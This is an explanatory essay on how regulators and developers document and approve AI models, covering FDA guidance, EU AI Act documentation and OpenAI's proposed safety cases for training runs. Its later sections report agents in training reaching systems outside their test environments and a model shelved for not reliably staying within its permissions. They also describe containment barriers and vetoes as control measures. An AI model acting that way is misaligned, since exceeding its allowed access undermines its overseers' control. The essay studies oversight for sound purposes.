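In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that sets out a framework for assessing the credibility of AI models that companies use to support applications for new drugs, such as a model that predicts which patients in a trial will have a severe reaction. The company states the question, defines what the model will contribute to answering it, and rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. It then plans its tests, runs them, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is adequate for that use. Setting the plan beforehand makes it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards.

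That framework does not cover an alarm sold as a medical device. For devices, the FDA has the predetermined change control plan, which suits trial and error particularly well. A company describes in its application the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The idea goes back to a 2019 discussion paper in which the FDA asked developers to set out how they would manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release updates. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

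The alarm's vendor might get permission to retrain every three months on new patients, as long as each version still catches two thirds of the patients whom the rounds miss. The vendor would still have to apply again to add a new measurement or sell the alarm for children. Approving such a plan means approving a method of producing alarms, so the selection problem could return with each update. To prevent this, the plan should state how many attempts the vendor may make and where the new test patients will come from.

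The EU's AI Act has the most detailed list of documentation requirements. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV. This includes the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the trade-offs the developers made, where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, any changes planned in advance, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years.

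These duties were not yet in force at the end of 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). General-purpose models have separate rules, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company addresses what the Act calls "systemic" risks.

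| Approver | What it wants to see | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators | Design choices, comparison with outcomes, monitoring, independent challenge | Guidance that supervisors don't enforce |
| FDA, AI supporting drug applications | The question, the model's role, its risk, a test plan and the results | Draft guidance from January 2025 |
| FDA, changes to AI devices | Planned changes, how the company will test them, their likely effects | Optional, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application |
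| EU, high-risk systems | Reasons for design choices, data origins, signed test reports | Law, with the duties postponed |

Neither the bank guidance nor Annex IV explicitly calls for developers to report how many variants they tried. A European inspector might work out the number from the test logs if they are complete, and a bank's challenger can ask for it. But a developer could follow either text faithfully without ever stating this number, which would have changed the hospital's decision about the 85%.

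### Safety cases for training runs

Most approval rules apply when somebody is about to sell or use a model. By 2026, some developers had to consider harm earlier, because agents in training had reached systems outside their test environments. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and its safeguards worked.

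On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run on their most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

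AMLAS is hard to apply to a training run because it starts from a described component and its place in a larger system. Before the run, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The argument has to rely on smaller or earlier models, which may behave differently, and on barriers that would contain the new model if it misbehaved. Claims about the barriers are easier to support because engineers can test the barriers by attacking them before the run begins.

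*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more detail. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers would also record where they had used a model's outputs, for instance to create training data or grade other models, so that they could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned.

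Individual vetoes are better than a process in which management can overrule the safety group. The reviewers would have the expertise and standing that effective challenge requires, but not the independence, because they all work for OpenAI and a delayed run costs the company money. An outside reviewer with a veto and access to the logs would provide that independence, though OpenAI would have to trust that person with its secrets.

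That month OpenAI also shelved one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The decision is evidence that the company's tests can stop a release, which gives its approvals more weight. They would carry still more if outsiders knew what failure rate OpenAI had been willing to accept and whether it had set that rate before the tests. If OpenAI now revises the model until a version passes, the record for that version should list GPT-6.1 Astra and every other version that took the same tests.
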